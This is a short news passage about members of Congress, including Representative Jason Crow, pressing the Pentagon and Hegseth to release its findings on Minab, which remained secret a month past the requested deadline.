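Legislators can demand records without a treaty, but they get them only if the government cooperates or they can compel it to. About two dozen Democratic senators asked the Pentagon for the Minab findings in the summer. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to name a release date by the 26th. A month after that deadline, the findings were still secret.
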